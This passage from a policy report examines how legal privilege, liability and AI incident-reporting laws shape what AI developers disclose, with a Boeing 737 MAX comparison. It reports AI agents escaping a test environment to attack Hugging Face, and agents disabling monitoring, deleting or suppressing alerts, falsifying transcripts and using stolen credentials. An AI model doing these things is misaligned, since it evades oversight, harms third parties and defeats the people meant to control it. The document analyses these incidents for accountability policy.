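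They knew that a report too unpleasant for OpenAI might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They said this had affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. It would include tracing the behaviour back to the training that produced it and judging whether the company's remedies would work. Wijk and colleagues did neither. OpenAI published its own account of the incident on 26 August, the same day as theirs, but they had not seen it beforehand or checked its claims.

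## Written findings, legal privilege and liability

Suppose a tester at an AI developer writes a memo in May warning that the AI agents she is testing could escape their test environment and reach the internet. The memo may prevent an attack if her manager reads it and fixes the problem. But if he ignores it and the agents shut down a hospital's computers in July, the hospital's lawyers will especially want the memo, because it shows that managers knew about the danger two months earlier.

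A company can still be liable for a risk it chose not to test for. Courts often consider what a company should have known as well as what it did know, and a judge may decide that a careful developer would have run the test. But proving that a manager ignored a memo is much easier than proving what a missing test would have found. Managers who expect outsiders to read their safety team's findings therefore have some reason to want fewer findings.

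Government lawyers already look for internal safety warnings. Florida is suing OpenAI and Sam Altman over the risks of ChatGPT and alleges that the company suppressed such warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

### The incentive not to investigate

American law has traditionally made a company liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employees broke company rules. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) ask whether this strict liability is the best way to make companies police their own staff.

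Strict liability makes a company pay for all the harm it causes, so the company has to count that harm when it decides how much risky business to do. This is a large advantage over negligence, under which a company pays only when it has been careless and can ignore the harm that happens despite its care. An AI developer under a negligence rule could run every required test, pay nothing for the disasters that the tests missed, and so train more dangerous models than it would if it had to pay for those disasters.

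Strict liability can discourage what Arlen and Kraakman call "policing measures", such as monitoring staff, investigating suspicions and reporting what turns up. These measures deter wrongdoing by making punishment more likely, but they also make the company more likely to be held liable for any wrongdoing that still occurs. Financial controls and careful hiring don't have this drawback, because they make wrongdoing harder without making the authorities more likely to hear about it. A company under strict liability may therefore spend freely on prevention but very little on finding out whether it worked.

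The risk that a regulator will obtain its findings can deter a company from investigating, as this example with invented numbers shows. A developer notices odd behaviour in one of its models. An investigation would cost $1 million and save the company $4 million in expected losses, mostly by keeping customers. It would also raise the company's expected penalties by $5 million, because a regulator might obtain the findings. The total cost is $6 million and the benefit is $4 million, so a company that considers only its own costs and benefits would not investigate, even if the investigation also saved other people $50 million.

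Now suppose the government cuts penalties by 80% for findings that a company reports itself. The extra penalties fall to $1 million and the total cost to $2 million, so the company investigates and comes out $2 million ahead. In this example, any cut above 40% would make investigating worthwhile. The company's calculation resembles that of an employee with a damaging finding, except that the company can decide before there is any finding to hide.

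Liability can also make a promise to investigate more believable. Managers may sincerely promise to look into every accident, but employees may doubt them if they foresee that investigating will be expensive and embarrassing. Arlen and Kraakman point out that liability can give the company an obvious reason to keep its word. This works only if the company would pay more for failing to investigate than for what it might find.

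### How leniency can shelter wrongdoing

A discount for confessing can also make it profitable to break the rules. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer can save $3 million by illegally leaving a training run unmonitored. The penalty is $20 million, and the regulator has a one-in-four chance of finding out. If the developer breaks the rule and says nothing, it expects to pay $5 million, so it is better off obeying. But if confessing earns a 90% discount, the developer can break the rule, report itself, pay $2 million and end up $1 million better off than a competitor that obeyed.

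In this case, the discount has to be above 75%, or the developer would expect to pay less by staying silent than by confessing. It also has to be below 85%, or the developer would profit by breaking the rule and then confessing. Doubling the penalty to $40 million would raise the upper limit to 92.5%, giving the regulator a wider range of discounts to choose from. But if the chance of discovery were only one in ten, a developer that broke the rule and stayed silent would pay an average of $2 million under the original $20 million penalty. No discount would deter it, because it would profit without confessing.

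Arlen and Kraakman favour high penalties, with reductions for companies that monitor, investigate and report. Even a company that did all three would owe the harm divided by the chance of detection. If a violation does $5 million of harm and the authorities detect a quarter of such violations, the most cooperative company owes $20 million, and a less cooperative one owes more. The American federal sentencing guidelines also reduce penalties for companies with compliance programmes, but Arlen and Kraakman conclude that the guidelines do not give them the right incentives to monitor and report.

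A formula that sets the penalty at the harm divided by the chance of detection fails for the worst AI risks. A disaster that did $100 billion of damage and had a one-in-ten chance of detection would require a penalty of $1 trillion, which few companies could pay. An even larger catastrophe would hardly go undetected, but the company might not survive to pay for it.

A second difficulty is that Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about employees who deliberately break the law, though they think their conclusions apply with some changes to accidents. A tester who finds that a model can help design a virus may not have found a violation, in which case there is no penalty to reduce. The company fears that someone will use her report in a lawsuit years later, and a regulator's leniency doesn't bind the people who sue.

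### Legal privilege

A company that investigates may try to keep the results out of court through legal privilege. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer that are made to get legal advice. It can also cover communications with an outside expert whom the lawyer hires to help give that advice. A related rule protects material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit.

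Legal privilege doesn't normally make the underlying facts secret. A log of what a model did doesn't become privileged just because a lawyer reads it. But an engineer's explanation of the log, which is the part most outsiders would find useful, may well be privileged if it was written at the lawyer's request.

A company generally loses legal privilege over a document if it shows it to an outsider, usually including an external auditor. A lawyer who wants to keep a report from the company's opponents therefore has a legitimate reason to keep it from the auditor too. Anthropic's default rule against showing privileged material to METR's embedded team is a normal precaution, but its effect depends on how much safety work Anthropic does through lawyers. If a developer's lawyers ran the investigation of every serious incident, an evaluator under the same terms could read thousands of routine test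 results without seeing the analysis of what went wrong.

Something similar has happened in cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks. It found that lawyers often run a company's whole response to an attack, although very few are experts in computer security. One investigator recalled answering to a company lawyer who specialised in real estate. CrowdStrike, a large security firm, reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

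When a company claims privilege for an investigation, courts consider whether its purpose was legal advice or ordinary business. They look at who hired the investigators, who supervised them and whom they worked with. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, lawyers therefore often tell investigators not to recommend improvements to the company's defences, and they limit direct conversations between the investigators and the company. Lawyers may also insist on a security firm that doesn't know the company's network well, presumably because a regular supplier would look like part of ordinary business.

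The lawyers also restrict which employees can read the conclusions, and they routinely refuse to give written material to insurers, regulators and the police. Increasingly, they tell investigators not to write a final report. As a result, a company's own engineers may not learn how to prevent another break-in, even when the company has paid experts to find out how the thieves got in.

The interviews don't show how many later attacks these habits caused, and people who find lawyers a nuisance may have been especially willing to be interviewed. The lawyers also may not get the secrecy they want. The Volokh Conspiracy's *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, which introduces an interview with two of the researchers, describes the lawyers' fight to keep such reports privileged as "frequently losing". This may explain why lawyers prefer that no report be written, since a judge can't order a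 company to hand over a report that doesn't exist.

The same habits would do more damage at an AI developer. Another security firm can often study a network breach, but when an AI model misbehaves, the only people who understand it may be the safety researchers who trained and tested it, and a lawyer could keep them from reading the conclusions. The external auditor might get a spoken summary and have nothing to check it against.

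OpenAI handled the Hugging Face attack much more openly than that, by publishing its own account and letting METR investigate.

### California's case against OpenAI

California opened a formal investigation of the attack in September 2026 and soon served a subpoena, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026). Despite OpenAI's openness, the state sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the commercial company, OpenAI Group, on 16 November.

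California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests while deliberately removing safeguards from the models it was testing. He also alleges that the attack was foreseeable, and that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The state also claims that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that agents gained administrator-level access to some of the company's critical systems. No court has ruled on these allegations, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes.

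The opening pages of the complaint quote no internal test reports or staff messages, even where they allege a breach of internal policy. In those pages, Bonta relies on OpenAI's public assurances, a public warning from current and former employees, and OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. He says OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. If so, the state may have had few internal records to quote.

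Some of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own safety publications. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes two that Bonta cites. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

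A cautious lawyer at another developer could easily conclude that it is safer to publish less. The state's treatment of the 80 incidents will strengthen that view. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a statement in which Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". But OpenAI itself reported those cases, and nobody has confirmed that they were all cyberattacks. If a company's honest count of its own mishaps makes headlines, it may count less carefully next time. Silence would not have been safe either, because the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information.

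OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents deviate from their instructions. He said it would continue to work constructively with the attorney general. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI also denies stonewalling and says it briefed Bonta's office several times. This may be compatible with the state's account of the investigation, since a company can give many briefings but few documents. OpenAI also says it has found no other incident as severe, while the state points to an intrusion into an Australian government health statistics site in June.

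The fines alone might not deter OpenAI. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be much higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled as a separate violation. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and wants a judge to order changes to how it operates, which would probably matter more.

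Internal safety records could become important during discovery, the stage before a trial when each side must hand over relevant documents. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery might produce a fuller account of what happened. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack. OpenAI could also claim privilege during discovery, and if the case settles early, the public may never see most of the documents.

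### Leniency, protected disclosure and record-keeping

The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has the best-known leniency policy for companies that report their own violations. When it issued the policy in 1995, it said it would generally not seek criminal charges against companies that took appropriate steps to deter, report and correct violations, as Arlen and Kraakman recount. The EPA can also waive the part of a civil penalty based on the violation's seriousness. A company that found the violation by chance, rather than through a systematic audit, gets a 75% reduction in that part instead.

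The EPA still reserves the right to recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. This addresses the problem of companies profiting from violations they later confess. Under a similar rule, the developer that left its training run unmonitored would have to pay back the $3 million it saved, so it could at best break even.

The EPA's policy would suit small breaches that AI developers catch early, such as a skipped required test. It would help less with the most alarming discoveries, because safety teams often find dangers that no rule covers, whereas a factory's pollution can be checked against a set limit. The EPA also excludes violations that caused serious harm, and a similar exclusion would probably have ruled out leniency for the Hugging Face attack. A developer also should not receive a reduced penalty merely for filing an incident report that the law already requires.

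By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had gone further and given environmental audits some form of privilege of their own, according to Arlen and Kraakman, who think these privileges also fail to encourage proper monitoring and reporting. A similar privilege in AI might make the tester in May more willing to write her memo, but it could also deprive the hospital of its best evidence that the company knew.

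Banking law offers narrower protection. Since 2006, a federal statute has let a bank give privileged documents to its supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else. A customer therefore can't demand the lawyers' analysis of a failure on the ground that the bank has already shared it with a supervisor.

An AI equivalent of the banking rule would remove a good excuse for withholding documents from regulators. It would not cover METR or other private evaluators unless lawmakers extended it to them. The banking rule protects a bank from third parties, not from the supervisor who receives the documents, so under an AI version OpenAI would still have little reason to volunteer its lawyers' analysis to an attorney general who might sue it. The rule would work better if developers could send such documents to a technical regulator that did not share them with the office bringing lawsuits.

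Leniency and the banking rule help little if the company never writes anything down, but a legal duty to keep records would help. Lawmakers could require developers to keep their raw test results, including failed runs, and to write a short explanation whenever someone dismisses an alarming result. A company would find it hard to claim privilege over records the law required it to keep, so external auditors could read them without a dispute over waiver.

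But a duty to keep records could strengthen the incentive not to investigate. If every test leaves a permanent record, each optional test raises the company's expected penalties, so managers may order fewer of them. Lawmakers would have to require certain tests as well, and perhaps offer leniency for violations that developers find through optional ones. The records would also need protection from the models, since OpenAI's agents have disabled monitoring and falsified transcripts.

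Schwarcz and colleagues propose a compromise for cyberattacks that seems to suit AI well. Material produced in response to an incident would be confidential whether or not a lawyer was involved, but the company would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Engineers could then argue frankly in writing about why a model escaped, and outsiders would still get the facts they needed to judge for themselves. Deciding which analysis to disclose would be difficult, because the sentence most useful to an auditor is often the most damaging in court. The protection would not cover the tester's memo from May, since she wrote it before any incident had occurred.

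## What AI laws require companies to tell regulators

A developer can refuse to let METR in, but the European Union and California require developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents to regulators. New York and Illinois will do the same from 1 January 2027. All four put the duty on the company, so safety staff report to regulators only through their managers, who decide whether something counts as an incident and what to say about it.

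| Law | What the company reports | Who answers for it | What outsiders can demand | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Advanced models in development, risk assessments, serious incidents | The company, through people authorised to represent it | Documents and access to the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, a report on each new model, critical incidents, risks from internal use | The company | Nothing beyond the state's ordinary powers, such as subpoenas | $1 million per violation |
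| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | The company | Whatever a new state office adds by regulation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same, plus an annual audit from 2028 | The company, which hires the auditor | The auditor can see all the material the audit needs | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### What the European Union can demand

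The AI Act applies to models on sale in the EU even if the developer is in San Francisco. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says developers must notify it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. Most of the relevant companies have signed the EU's code of practice, which sets out one way to comply.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides responsibility for the most serious risks into four jobs. Managers own the risks that their work creates, and an executive who doesn't own those risks supports and monitors them. Someone else, such as a head of internal audit, gives assurance that the arrangement works. The board or another independent body oversees the whole process. This structure is close to the three lines model. All of these people answer to someone inside the company.

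Signatories also have to decide in advance how much risk they will accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this stops them from loosening the limit just before a release, although they choose the limit themselves. The code requires outside evaluation of the most advanced models unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the company looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the second exception could cover a lot of releases. According to the code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company doesn't retaliate against staff who take concerns to the authorities.

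The Commission can demand information from any of these developers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, someone legally authorized to represent the company must provide it. The company's lawyers may respond instead, but the company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading. A head of safety could draft the whole reply without being named in it. A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks the maximum fine in the table, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

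If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can test the model itself, under rules that took effect on 10 August 2026. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets officials request the model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. They may have all the access that employees have, and more. They can also tell the company to switch off any logging that would reveal what they are doing, which would prevent managers from watching the tests and preparing explanations for bad results. OpenAI has not given its evaluators comparable access.

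The Commission can also appoint outside experts to run the tests. It judges their independence partly by whether they have gone at least 12 months without a contract with the developer or a competing developer. The developer can object to an expert, but it must give reasons, and the Commission decides.

These powers help less when the problem is how managers responded to a warning. Mondaq reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can interview people and inspect premises when it investigates a product that a developer has built on its own model. Mondaq does not list interviews among the office's powers over the models themselves. An official might therefore be able to question a tester about ChatGPT, but have to rely on documents and the office's own tests when investigating the underlying model.

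### The first European requests

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. Another went to leading developers and covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release.

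The AI Office also asked about the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. Both companies had already volunteered documents. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments since. The Commission received their replies on 24 November.

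In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a defence, because the incidents happened during tests and the AI Act exempts some research and testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the act, complain that the rules don't apply to the research, testing or development phase. But a Commission spokesman says it can enforce the law from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans*. The Commission's reading makes more sense, since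 a hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not the model was on sale. If a court preferred the narrower reading, though, Europe could lose much of its power over the kind of incident that has worried regulators most.

The AI Office also has only about 125 staff, which Benifei says is nowhere near enough. The EU has broad rights of access, but it needed months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export control orders.

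### California and New York

California's SB 53 depends more on what companies choose to put in their reports. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, a developer must publish a safety framework, and its report on each new frontier model must describe the role of any outside evaluators, though the developer isn't required to use any.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models every three months, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. This is probably the law's most useful reporting duty, because it covers internal-only models, such as those at OpenAI on which Transluce can't publish results. But the company writes the summary, and SB 53 doesn't let officials run their own tests or question the person who wrote the assessment.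 When California wanted more information about the Hugging Face attack, its attorney general had to issue a subpoena.

The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law firm ZwillGen explains that for large developers, this includes statements about whether they follow their own framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A manager who sincerely believes a weak argument for a model's safety may therefore be within the law, but probably not after reading several memos refuting it. This makes the safety team's written objections valuable, since they can show what the manager had reason to believe.

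The maximum fine of $1 million is small for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every 53 minutes. The largest European fine for the same company would be $300 million. Fines for several violations can add up, and a public lawsuit may worry managers more than the fine. Even so, a company that considered only the money could easily decide not to report a problem that might delay a release by a week.

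New York's RAISE Act will work in much the same way, with reports going to the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks. A new office there will administer the law and can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This rulemaking power could matter more than the text of the act, because the office could ask for better reports without waiting for the legislature. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that the office can also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own.

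### The annual audit in Illinois

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law sets detailed requirements for auditors' competence and for screening out conflicts of interest. DLA Piper (2026) explains that the auditor must have access to all necessary materials and must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules.

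The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the auditor's report. The company publishes a summary and a redacted version within 30 days, according to a summary of the law by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. The company must also keep the report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The audit has two weaknesses. First, it checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework, so a developer that promises little, as Anthropic does in its legal framework, will pass more easily. Second, the developer chooses the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the trial there, and an auditor banned from owning shares in the developer can still want its contract renewed.

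Two California bills from 2025 tried to address the quality of auditors. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could have used a certificate as a defence in some lawsuits over injuries or property damage. This would have given them a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with a way for people to report misconduct. A register would help a developer's customers find out who had examined a model and whether anyone had complained about that auditor, but it wouldn't show that the auditor was competent.

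In July 2026, two members of Congress from different parties had a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act". Their proposal, which is similar to SB 813, would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. DLA Piper reports that Virginia has also told its officials to study the idea. A federal audit could eventually replace the one in Illinois, since Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a process there for accepting federal requirements that are equivalent or stricter.

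The White House accord of 29 September 2026 addresses some of the same subjects as these laws but is not legally binding. The heads of six companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no regulator can demand the auditor's findings or fine a company for failing to hire an auditor. A company that breaks the accord might still face legal trouble, because California has cited OpenAI's public assurances in its lawsuit. Someone would have to discover the breach, and a court would have to treat the promise as one that customers relied on.

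### One incident, from the engineer to the state

A hypothetical developer uses AI agents to write its own software. On Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer discovers that one of the agents has switched off a monitor, deleted the alerts and used a stolen password to enter another company's server.

The engineer can cause the first delay herself if she spends two days checking that she hasn't misread the logs, a sensible step before accusing a colleague's project of a break-in. SB 53 doesn't make her personally responsible for telling the state. California's Office of Emergency Services must accept incident reports from any member of the public, according to the text published by CounselStack. But the office isn't on SB 53's list of protected recipients, so she would be safer going to the attorney general.

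Suppose a colleague tells the head of safety about a stolen password, and the head of safety has to decide whether it is a "critical safety incident". California's definition includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The head of safety could argue that one stolen password falls well short of that. She might be right, but she might also know that the head of research is hoping for this answer. Nobody outside the company reviews her decision, because the state doesn't receive a list of the incidents that a company considered and decided didn't qualify.

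If the head of safety thinks it does qualify, the company's lawyers work out when the report is due. Suppose that an internal panel takes until Friday 12 March to agree with her. The deadlines then differ by almost two weeks, depending on what starts the clock:

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Thursday 4 March |
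| EU code, if this is a serious cybersecurity breach | The company learns of the model's involvement | 5 days | Saturday 6 March |
| New York, in the governor's wording | The company's own determination | 72 hours | Monday 15 March |
| California | Discovery | 15 days | Tuesday 16 March |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the New York wording from a memo that Governor Kathy Hochul issued when she signed the first version of the act. A rule like this lets a company delay the report by delaying the panel. Illinois's rule is better because the 72 hours can start before managers agree on what to call the event. But the company could still argue that it didn't "learn" anything until the engineer told a manager, or that her first look at the logs wasn't enough for a reasonable belief. A time stamp on her first message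 would settle much of this argument.

If lives are also at risk, as they may be when the server belongs to a hospital, California and Illinois both require the company to warn the appropriate authorities within 24 hours.

An executive then approves the wording. California requires four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. IRMI, which publishes information for the insurance industry, lists the same four for New York. The executive could write that an internal agent "stopped a monitoring process and made an unauthorised connection". This would be true, but it would omit the most worrying part, that the agent had deleted the alerts. The ban on misleading statements might cover the omission, though a lawyer could argue that the law calls for a short statement and the company provided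 one. SB 53 doesn't require the executive to show the engineer the final text.

It is much harder to leave out a detail under the EU's requirements than in a one-paragraph report, because the company must send several reports to officials who can ask for the logs. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a report under the code must include the chain of events, the root cause and any corrective action. The company must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

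The chief executive could also decide not to report. If the chance of discovery were one in four, the expected fine for a first violation in Illinois would be at most $250,000. From 2028, the annual auditor might find the engineer's message, though perhaps not until a year later. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the act expressly rules out private lawsuits under it. The attacked company might find its own evidence and sue on other grounds, if it realises where the attack came from.

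California exempts incident reports from its public records law, though officials can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). This secrecy makes it easier for a company to be frank about a weakness that criminals could exploit. But an evaluator such as METR might not see the report, in which case it couldn't tell officials if the company had described the same incident differently in an interview.

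Lawmakers could easily remove several of these opportunities. They could count the reporting deadline from when an employee first reports the facts in writing, and require the company to attach that report to its filing. They could also require the company to keep a list of the incidents it decided not to report, with reasons, for the auditor or regulator to inspect. A company would then find it riskier to talk the head of safety out of her first opinion, because the opinion would still be on the list.

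### The case for one accountable voice

Putting the duty on the company makes sense because only the company can easily gather what its employees know. The engineer knows what the agent did, but a security specialist may know what was on the server, and the head of research may know where else the same model is running. The company can also switch the agent off, warn the victim and pay for the damage, none of which the engineer could do alone.

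A regulator also needs to know whom to hold responsible. If 50 testers each had to report whatever worried them, the AI Office's 125 staff might receive 50 different accounts of one event, some of them wrong. The company could also blame a junior tester for reporting late, even if the report was late because a manager had refused to pay for better monitoring. When the law places the duty on the company, the company can't use the way it divides work among its staff as an excuse.

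The main argument against this arrangement is that the people who speak for the company may have caused the problem. OpenAI's answer to Congress in August, for example, left out the warnings that two employees had reportedly given executives before the Hugging Face attack. Someone who receives only the company's official account can't tell whether the people who know most about the danger agree with it.

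Company fines also fall mostly on shareholders. An executive who softens a report may protect this year's bonus, while the company pays the fine three years later, when she may have left. Larger fines would give directors more reason to supervise her, but they could discourage honest reports, much as strict liability can discourage investigations.

This matters more when the regulator can find out little without the company's help. The Commission can compare a developer's account with the model's behaviour and demand more documents, which gives it some protection against a misleading summary. A California official who receives one short statement has very little protection. It would help her most if each filing stated whether any safety staff who worked on the incident disagreed with the company's account, and included any disagreement. The company would still submit a single account, but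 a false "no" would be much easier to prove than a misleading description of the risk.

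## Employees with legal duties to regulators in other industries

AI laws let a developer speak for its safety staff. Some older laws instead give certain employees their own duties to regulators, though the employer still pays their salaries. Aircraft makers employ engineers who approve parts of their planes on the government's behalf, companies in the European Union employ data protection officers who deal with the privacy authority, and banks employ internal auditors whose reports the banking supervisor can read.

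Of these industries, aviation most closely resembles AI. Few outsiders understand a new airliner as well as the people who designed it, and a delay can cost the manufacturer billions of dollars. Aviation also has the fullest public record, because two crashes led investigators to ask what engineers with legal duties to the regulator had known and whom they had told.

### How Boeing's employees certify Boeing's planes

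The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new American airliner before anyone can sell it in the country. Congress first let the government delegate some of this work in the 1920s. For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers to do it, many of them employees of the manufacturer, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency.

In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises a company, rather than a person, to carry out delegated work. The company runs a unit of employees, called unit members, who do this work. Boeing appointed and managed about 1,500 unit members, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

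A unit member might check whether the test results for a part meet an FAA rule and, if they do, record a finding that the part complies. The FAA is supposed to review such findings based on risk, and it issues the certificate. While she does this work, she is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. Boeing must give her enough authority and keep her other duties from interfering with this work. But Boeing also sets her salary, and its managers supervise her.

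The FAA can remove someone who performs the delegated work badly, but it seldom does. In one case under the older system, it refused to renew an engineer's appointment more than three years after it first had concerns about him.

The FAA meant to delegate routine, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical for itself. In 2013, it delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks, about a third, to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the plane, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks, or 87%.

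### What the unit members knew about the 737 MAX

A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing the 346 people on board. Software called MCAS played a central part in both crashes. It could push the plane's nose down without the pilot's command, and it relied on a single sensor.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several occasions when Boeing's unit members had information the FAA would have wanted. In a flight simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing had assumed that pilots would react faster. Several unit members knew about the test between 2015 and 2018, but none told the FAA. In 2016 a unit member asked whether MCAS could activate repeatedly and how pilots would cope. Boeing made minor adjustments, decided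 that no requirement had been violated, and did not pass the question on to the FAA.

In 2013 a unit member approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because colleagues feared that calling it a "new function" would bring more certification work and pilot training. Boeing later told the committee that the team had only agreed to keep the name MCAS. The meeting record includes both that decision and the plan to describe the software differently outside the company.

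The unit members may not have broken any rule. They had to decide whether the plane met specific requirements, and no rule obliged them to report a worrying test or an unanswered question. Some had raised concerns with colleagues, who explained them away. An AI law that required safety staff to certify compliance with a company's own framework could also leave concerns unreported. A tester could truthfully certify that the company had run every promised test and say nothing about the odd behaviour she saw between two of them.

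Boeing's organisation also made informal warnings less likely. Managers and advisers stood between unit members and the FAA's experts, partly to spare the agency too many separate inquiries. An international team of aviation authorities found that Boeing's procedures let unit members contact the FAA's Boeing office only on technical questions about how to show compliance. One engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that under the old one, "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" for not deciding as the FAA would.

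### How much pressure they felt

Boeing surveyed its unit members in November 2016, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. More than 520 people took part, about a third of the unit. Of these, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and four in five of that group had perceived it more than once. Of all respondents, 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, the schedule, and confusion between their roles as company experts and as the FAA's representatives.

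Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, emphasised to Congress that 97% of the employees who answered a survey understood the process for reporting undue pressure. That figure offers limited reassurance, because an employee can know how to complain and still be afraid to. The survey also doesn't show how often employees approved something they should have rejected, and those who didn't reply may have felt more or less pressure than those who did.

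The FAA asked again between May and July 2021, after both crashes. Levin's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* reports that 35% of those surveyed raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence. That is almost the same percentage as before, but it probably represents only 11 people. Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues* reports that the FAA spoke to 32 of about 1,400 unit members. More usefully, employees said in the interviews that the pressure wasn't always overt and could come from fellow engineers trying to stay on schedule, which a ban on threats by managers would not prevent.

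Boeing also repeated its own survey in 2019 and got a 60% response rate, compared with the 30–40% typical of such surveys, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*. Boeing did not release the full results, so outsiders couldn't compare them with those from 2016.

### Warnings that reached the FAA

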